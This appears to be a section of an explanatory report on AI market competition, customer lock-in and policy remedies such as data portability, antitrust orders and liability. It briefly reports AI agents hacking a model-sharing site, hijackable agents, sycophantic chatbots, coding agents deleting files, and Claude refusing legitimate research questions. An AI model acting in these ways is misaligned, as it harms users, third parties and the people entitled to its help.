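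*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every leading AI company invest too little in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. Anthropic has had no incident as severe as OpenAI's, when hundreds of its agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but Benton attributes this partly to luck. He was about to join METR when he wrote this, so he still worked in the field but no longer depended on Anthropic's success.

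Anthropic has also loosened its own rules. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, objected that the latest version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risks are under control. Customers who chose Anthropic for its earlier commitments now have weaker ones. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that it can do this much better as a leading developer.

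### How firmly customers are held

ChatGPT's early lead did not secure its market share, but the fall in its share doesn't show that many people left. If ChatGPT had 50 of 100 users and 8 new users all chose rivals, its share would fall to 46.3%, close to Sensor Tower's figure, even though it had kept all its users.

Ramp's figures show that many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is half of the businesses that paid for AI and 70% of OpenAI's customers. Many businesses seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

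Still, a business that pays for two models may depend mainly on one. Using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. In most of those firms, one model accounted for over 90% of use, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the firms were experimenting with the others. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy's paper, suggests that businesses use several providers because they are wary of lock-in. Both explanations may be right, since a firm that sends 5% of its work to a second model has already taken some of the steps needed to switch.

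The Azure figures count models rather than companies, and Azure did not offer Claude at the time. OpenRouter's data are more relevant to Anthropic. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of the demand came from users of the previous Sonnet, and rival models lost little. Developers may have stayed with Claude because switching was a nuisance or because they preferred it.

Switching costs delayed the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic but did not prevent it. The department planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August, but Claude was part of several systems, including Palantir's Maven data platform, and the removal took until October, about eight months after the designation. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described this as a fast-tracked migration.

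Consumers have less to reconnect, but a chatbot with memory may know a user's projects and preferences, which a rival would have to learn from scratch. Linking an assistant to email and calendars also makes switching harder. In the Toulouse School of Economics paper *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) expect switching to become harder as personal agents learn more about their users, although they do not measure this. GPT-4o's fall clearly showed that defaults hold people within one product, but it is weaker evidence that defaults stop people from trying another company's app.

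OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) describes ChatGPT's popularity with consumers as a "flywheel" that brings AI into workplaces. Familiarity with ChatGPT probably helps OpenAI sell to businesses, but it isn't decisive, since Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among Ramp's customers.

### Why companies may launch too soon

A company that expects early customers to stay has a reason to launch before it has finished testing. Choi and colleagues examine this in a model with two companies and two periods. Each company has a product that may be unsafe, and can either launch it now or test it privately and launch later. A company alone in the market earns 1 unit of profit per period if its product is safe. If the product is unsafe, it causes a disaster and the company pays *L* units in damages. If both companies launch at the same time, they share the market and any damages equally. If only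 one launches early and its product proves safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, after the other arrives.

Let *λ* be the chance that a product is unsafe. The expected profit from launching an untested product for one period is

(1 − *λ*) − *λL*

When this is negative and private tests catch every unsafe product, the two companies together do best by waiting. But a company that launches early also gains a larger share of the later market. If both companies value later profits as much as present ones, this advantage is worth

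*P* × (*k* − ½)

where *P* is the chance that both products are safe. If the advantage exceeds the expected loss from launching untested, both companies launch early, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

For example, suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe and damages are 4.5 units. The expected loss from an early launch is then 0.1. Suppose also that the risks are partly correlated, so that both products are safe 72% of the time, and that an early launch secures 70% of the later market. The advantage is then 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144. The table gives one company's expected profit over both periods.

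| | Rival launches now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Test first | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Launching now is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both launch and earn 0.39 each. Each would have earned 0.44 if both had tested first.

Whether the companies rush or test first depends on how much of the market an early launch secures. Above about 64%, both rush. Between 57% and 64%, a company rushes only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues describe as fear of missing out. Below 57%, both test first. A race is more likely when the products are similar, because if one is safe the other probably is too, and an early launcher will then have a competitor to hold off.

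Making companies pay more for harm helps, but damages set at the right level for a monopolist do not stop two companies from racing. Choi and colleagues show that this level is the total harm divided by (1 + *C*), where *C* is the benefit to consumers from a safe product. If the harm is 9 units and consumers gain 1, damages should be 4.5. Both companies still rushed in the earlier example, which used that figure.

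Competition can also cause too much delay. When private tests are unreliable and the products are similar, each company may wait for its rival to launch and reveal the danger. In the model, harm becomes obvious after one period and the company can then withdraw the product. Neither assumption holds for an open-weight AI system whose flaws emerge slowly.

ChatGPT's shrinking share suggests that launching early secures less of the AI market than companies may have expected, which would weaken the reason to rush. But Calvin quotes Anthropic as saying that "you can't do safety from second place", and a company that believes this will feel pressure to launch early even if customers switch easily.

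### When newcomers can be less safe

Safety expectations can also help a newcomer take customers from an established company. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, assume that the public and regulators watch large companies more closely. A large company therefore has to give up more performance than a smaller one to protect its reputation.

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, each company trains a simple statistical predictor. The company labels a fraction *α* of its training data with the best-performing answers and the rest with the safest answers. If the two kinds of answer are 1 unit apart, a predictor trained on unlimited data ends up *α* from the safest answer and 1 − *α* from the best-performing one. Each error is the square of the corresponding distance.

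If the established company's safety error may not exceed 0.49, *α* can be at most 0.7, which leaves a performance error of 0.3² = 0.09. More data can't reduce that error, because the company deliberately trains on some answers that perform less well. A newcomer with no safety limit can set *α* to 1. Its only performance error then comes from having too little data, and once that error falls below 0.09, it outperforms the established company even if the established company has unlimited data.

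The newcomer's advantage shrinks when safety and performance require similar answers, because the established company then gives up less performance to be safe. It also shrinks when both companies face similar safety standards. With settings based on real language models, halving the gap between the two standards multiplies the data a newcomer needs by about 8, or by about 15 when the gap is already small. Holding newcomers to the same standard would therefore prevent them from competing by being less safe, but would also protect the established companies.

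DeepSeek fits this model better than Anthropic does. It entered the market later with weaker safeguards, although price and openness also explain its growth. Anthropic gained on OpenAI while promising more safety, which the model does not predict. In the model, customers care only about performance, and safety matters only if a company falls below the required standard. Some of Anthropic's customers may have been willing to pay for safety above that standard.

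### When safety should sell

A buyer has a reason to pay for a safer model if the harm it prevents would fall on the buyer and if the buyer can tell that the model is safer. Suppose the safer model reduces the chance of a failure by *d*, and a failure does *H* dollars of harm in total. The buyer bears a fraction *b* of the harm and perceives a fraction *v* of the difference in risk. The safer model is worth buying if

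*v* × *b* × *d* × *H* > its extra cost

For society, it is worth buying if *d* × *H* exceeds the extra cost.

For example, suppose a failure would do $1 million of harm, and a safer model reduces its yearly chance from 3% to 1%. The model prevents $20,000 of expected harm a year, so society gains from the purchase if it costs $6,000 more than its rival. A buyer who would bear all the harm and sees the full reduction in risk will buy it, but one who would bear half the harm and sees half the reduction values the added safety at only $5,000 and will choose the rival.

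| Failure | Whether buyers can see the difference | Who bears the harm | Whether safety should sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes files | Usually, after some use | The buyer | Yes |
| A hijacked agent leaks customer records | Partly, through security tests | The buyer and its customers | Partly |
| A chatbot flatters its user | Often not | Mostly the user | Weakly |
| A model helps someone make a weapon | Rarely | Strangers | No |

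Businesses that use Claude for coding mostly fall in the first two rows, so some of Anthropic's growth could be due to its models' alignment, even if buyers call it reliability. Safety and capability are hard to separate in these uses.

A false reputation for safety has the opposite effect. Buyers will pay for a difference they wrongly believe exists, which gives the seller a reason to spend money on looking safe instead of being safe. Because alignment is as hard to measure as Cotra describes, buyers may not find out for years.

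Better information would not solve the problem in the last row. Anthropic's biological safeguards protect everyone, but the customers who notice them are mostly researchers whose legitimate questions Claude refuses to answer. Those researchers can get an answer from a less careful company, and the people the safeguards protect don't choose which model the researchers use.

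## Measures to loosen the hold of dominant AI systems

People who would prefer a safer AI system may stay with the one they have because switching is a nuisance or because somebody else chose it for them. Courts, regulators and rival companies have tried to change this.

| What the measure changes for the adopter | Example | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | Export and import of chat histories | Available, but incomplete |
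| Cost of switching | EU order giving rival chatbots free access to WhatsApp | In force while Meta appeals |
| Default | US limits on Google's contracts for its Gemini app | In force, with both sides appealing |
| Payoff from an unsafe system | Lawsuits against the companion service Character.AI | Company bankrupt, service kept running by a sale |
| Payoff from an unsafe system | Government bans on Chinese models | Limited mostly to official use |
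| Speed of early adoption | Taxes or delays for risky uses | Mainly a theoretical proposal |

More competition is not enough to make AI safer, because the rivals that gain from it may be the cheapest or most agreeable. Acting early also matters, because in Arthur's model the cost of reversing a lead rises roughly with the square of the lead's length.

### Taking a chat history elsewhere

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. OpenAI has let ChatGPT users download their chats since 2023. In October 2025, Anthropic began letting users import memories into Claude. Users ask their old chatbot to write out the information it has about them, then paste the answer into Claude.

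Users who switch AI systems can't take everything with them. Under EU guidance, the GDPR right to data portability doesn't cover what a company has inferred about someone, which could include a chatbot's note that a user likes reassurance. Users who transfer a list of memories also still have to reconnect their email and calendar.

Suppose a user values a safer chatbot at $20 more than their current one, but would lose $30 worth of saved context by switching. They would stay, but if an import tool cut the loss to $10, they would switch. The same tool would also help someone who wants a more flattering chatbot, because portability makes it easier for people to act on whatever preferences they already have.

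Tools that let users move their saved context to another AI system still work after a company has become dominant, because saved context is a switching cost and not a network effect. Nobody seems to have measured how many people have switched because of these tools.

Privacy is a serious objection to letting users move their chat history between companies. The history can contain medical worries and other people's secrets, and moving it leaves copies with both companies. Letting users choose which memories to move and delete the originals would reduce the risk. A transfer can also carry the old chatbot's faults over to the new one. The "spores" that Lopez found on Reddit, for example, were a homemade form of portability, meant to revive a persona on another company's model.

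### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Switching to a rival AI assistant can also be harder when it is missing from an app people already use. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose AI assistants other than its own from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*. When the ban took effect on 15 January 2026, those users had to open a separate app or use Meta AI.

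In March, Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but EU regulators thought the fee was so high that it had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June they ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the policy changed. Meta could face fines of up to 10% of its yearly turnover if it disobeys, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, as Ribera (2026) explained in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*.

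Two days after the order, Ferrari and Crofts (2026) reported in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe* that Poke, a small rival assistant, would return. ChatGPT followed on 13 July, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. These returns show that the order restored access, but not that it changed which assistants people use.

The Commission acted early because, according to Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy, the market might otherwise tip before the investigation was over. The order came less than five months after the ban took effect. By contrast, the US government sued Google over search in October 2020, and the resulting limits on its contracts took effect in February 2026. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* uses the Google case to argue that antitrust law is too slow for fast-moving technology.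 The WhatsApp order partly answers this criticism, but the Commission has used this emergency power only twice under its current rules, and Meta appealed in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May.

Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta objects to the order because it gives OpenAI and other large companies a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. Ribera replied that Meta only has to go back to what it was doing before. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision also rejected Meta's argument that rival assistants strained its systems. Meta still has a point about price, since a modest fee might also have kept the market open. Poke told Ferrari and Crofts that it would accept reasonable charges.

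The order has no safety condition, so a chatbot that flatters its users gets the same free access as one that doesn't. ChatGPT on WhatsApp doesn't require an account, which makes it easier to try and presumably means OpenAI knows less about who is using it.

In July the Commission also told Google to give rival assistants equal access to features of its Android phone system. Google must make most of the changes by August 2027, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. These rules also promote competition between assistants regardless of which is safer.

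### Google's contracts for Gemini

In August 2024 the US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google had paid phone makers, browser developers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. About half of all US searches went through these defaults.

When he set the remedies in September 2025, Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, included Google's Gemini chatbot app, so that Google could not use its dominance in search to win the chatbot market. The US Department of Justice lists four kinds of contract term that the decision forbids. Google may not

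- require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to get Google's app store or other apps
- make its payments for placing one app depend on the placement of another
- make payments depend on keeping Gemini on a device for more than a year
- stop a partner from also distributing a rival's AI product.

The final judgment, issued in December 2025, requires Google to renegotiate every year any contract that makes its search engine or AI app the default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). The contracts cannot renew automatically, and a manufacturer can choose a different default for each device, as Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* explains.

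Google is still allowed to pay to be the default search engine. Mehta accepted that banning payments could open the market, but he expected most phone makers to keep Google's search engine anyway because it was the best. Google would then keep its position and save tens of billions of dollars, while phone makers would lose income and might raise prices or spend less on new products. State governments argued on appeal that under his ruling Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

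A yearly auction gives rivals a chance to bid, but it rewards the company that expects to earn the most from each user. If one company's chatbot earns $12 a year per user and a rival's more careful one earns $10, the first company can afford to bid more. If the extra $2 came from keeping people talking for longer, the auction would favour a trait that makes the chatbot less safe.

The limits have had little visible effect so far. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) says that Google's share of US search showed no sign of shrinking by August, and that Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market rose from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30%. The group campaigns for stronger remedies, and the limits were not in effect for over a year of that period. Gemini's models also improved, so the rise doesn't show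 how much Google's defaults contributed.

Gemini's growth complicates the case for restricting Google. OpenAI estimated ChatGPT's share of the US market at about 85% in December 2024. If Google's control of phones and browsers helped Gemini catch up, Google's defaults weakened ChatGPT's early lead.

Some of the most valuable placements may also fall outside the rules. In January 2026 Apple agreed to use Gemini to power its voice assistant, Siri. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) describes the deal as worth billions of dollars over several years. Apple is buying a model from Google, not being paid to promote the Gemini app, so the one-year limit presumably doesn't apply. Mehta also refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini in its own Chrome browser, because Meta, Microsoft and others promote their AI in the same way.

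Both sides have appealed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that they had asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December.

### Sharing the leader's data

Limits on new contracts don't remove advantages that Google gained under the old ones. A search engine learns from what people type and click, so the more people use it, the better it gets. In one week's sample of 3.7 million distinct search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Microsoft's Bing. Mehta therefore ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results for up to five years.

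This measure weakens increasing returns at their source by giving rivals some of the benefit that the leader gets from its extra users. In the worked example of Arthur's model, the market locks in once the lead passes 20. If rivals received half of that benefit, the threshold would rise to 40. A market with a lead of 30 would then reopen without anyone paying adopters to switch, but one with a lead of 100 would stay locked in.

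Sharing search records creates a privacy risk, since people type their illnesses and addresses into search engines. The court required Google to anonymise the data before sharing it and allowed a year to set up this and the other arrangements. It also excluded some of the data the government had asked for. The more carefully Google removes rare searches that could identify someone, the less rivals learn about the unusual queries where they are furthest behind.

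Sharma still thinks data sharing is more promising than the contract limits. He discloses that a competitor of Google helped fund his research. Even he notes that a rival can use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and that this share is due to fall, so the rival would have to invest heavily in its own search system.

### Choice screens

A choice screen removes the default by making people pick a product when they set up a device. In December 2009 Microsoft settled an EU case by agreeing to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers from March 2010. Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, then lost users in Europe, but it was already losing them before the screen appeared and also declined in countries that never had one, so the screen's effect is hard to identify. In 2013 the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for leaving the screen off about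 15 million computers for 14 months.

The evidence from phones is clearer. The EU has required a choice of search engines on Android phones since 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had lost little of its market share. He cited this finding when he refused to order choice screens in the United States.

Most people seem to have chosen Google when asked to pick a search engine, which suggests that they were not using it only because it was the default. They knew the name, and its results were good, partly because years as the default had supplied it with data. A choice screen for chatbots might do more, since several have similar abilities and many people have already tried more than one. But nobody can judge a chatbot's honesty from a name and a logo, so the screen would mostly favour familiar brands. A safety rating beside each name would help only if somebody could measure alignment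 well enough to provide one.

### Lawsuits and Character.AI

Liability can make an unsafe system less profitable even if its users are happy with it. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Other families also sued.

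Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, before any court had found it liable. In January 2026, the company and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases. Regulators and legislators were also pressing Character.AI, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change. Even so, the lawsuits are the clearest example here of a measure that made an existing product safer for some of its users.

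Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running and most users' data will go to the new owner, but under-18s' accounts will not be transferred. According to TechSpot, 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

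The owners therefore lost a company once valued at over $1 billion, but its users stayed. Buyers in this kind of bankruptcy sale usually acquire the assets free of most old claims. But the new owner will be liable for any harm it causes, which gives it some reason to keep the safeguards.

Bankruptcy also limits how well liability deters a small company. Suppose a feature would earn $1 million and has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million, so a company that had to pay for all the harm would drop the feature. A company with only $32 million to lose faces an expected loss of $640,000 and would keep the feature. Compulsory insurance could correct this, but it would make it harder for small firms to enter the market.

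*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) supports liability over advance restrictions in many circumstances. In its model, two competing technologies may each turn out to be harmful, and nobody knows which until people use them. Companies that expect to pay for harm consider the risk when they choose what to develop, whereas a ban may block a technology that would have proved safe. The argument is weaker when companies could not pay or victims never connect the harm with the product.

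The usual objection to liability is that it discourages innovation. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study of medical implants in which Galasso and Luo found that patenting fell by 35% when it seemed that product liability might be extended. That is a large loss if the implants that were never developed would have been safe. A narrower rule covering only known dangers, such as chatbots that discourage suicidal users from seeking help, would leave developers freer to try other things.

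### Bans on Chinese models

Governments can also refuse to use systems they consider unsafe. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state employees' official devices in January 2025, and Australia's government banned it from its own devices days later. These bans work regardless of a product's market share, because an employer can order its staff to stop using it.

The bans on Chinese AI apps were not designed to control the wider market, and American companies went on adopting Chinese models. Banning an app also doesn't stop a supplier from downloading the model and building a product on it under another name.

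A model's nationality is a rough guide to its safety. In CAISI's tests, agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were easy to hijack, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. A ban on all Chinese models would exclude both but allow an American open-weight model whose owner had removed its safeguards. Governments have other reasons to avoid Chinese suppliers, including fear of espionage, and a rule based on nationality is cheaper to apply than one based on tests.

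A purchasing rule based on tests would give developers a reason to improve. For example, a government could refuse to buy any agent that was hijacked in more than a set share of tests, whoever made it. But a government doesn't always reward safety, as the Pentagon's removal of Claude showed. That removal was also slow, so even a buyer that can order a change may need months to carry it out.

### Slower adoption

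If switching back from a technology will be difficult, one option is to adopt it less widely at the start. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model when this is worthwhile. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, but nobody knows at first whether it will. If it does, some sectors can return to the old technology and others cannot. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harmed students.

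A sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (loss from being stuck with it)

*μ* is the chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if one is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so more sectors should adopt AI as time passes, starting with the least dangerous uses.

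In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the new technology has a 20% initial chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one, and the yearly harm in those sectors ranges from one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table applies Acemoglu and Lensman's formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

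| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of a disaster | Sectors that should have adopted, new technology growing 2.6% a year | Sectors that should have adopted, new technology growing 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm grows with a technology's power, so being stuck with a stronger technology is worse. When the harm is smaller than the benefit, the result reverses and faster improvement justifies faster adoption. They warn that the results depend on their assumptions. The 40 or 60 years come from an example and are not a forecast for AI.

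In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too early because they ignore harm to others. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy yet profitable for social media companies. A tax on each sector's use of the technology, equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore, would correct both problems. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each sector, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until they know more.

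These measures favour safer uses of AI over dangerous ones, but not a safer model over a rival used for the same job. A tax that varied with each model's safety record could favour the safer model, if regulators could measure alignment. Delay also helps mostly before a sector adopts AI. Once a sector is locked in, a tax can still raise money from it but can't reverse the adoption.

In the model, people learn about the danger by waiting. Gans assumes instead that harm shows up only when people use the technology. Suppose universal adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of also causing harm of 4. The expected result in the first period is a loss of 0.2, but using the technology reveals whether it is safe. If it is, people keep it and gain another 1, and if it isn't, they stop. With the second period counted at 90% of its value, that future benefit is worth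 0.63 on average, so immediate adoption gives an expected net gain of 0.43.

If people can't stop, they also suffer the harm in the second period, which subtracts a further 0.81 on average and turns the decision's gain into a loss of 0.38.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o partly fits both assumptions. Users noticed the flattery that the company's tests had missed, but a test for sycophancy already existed, so OpenAI could have learned of the problem without a release. OpenAI was also able to withdraw the update, which no developer can do with a model people have downloaded. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for chatbots that a company can switch off.
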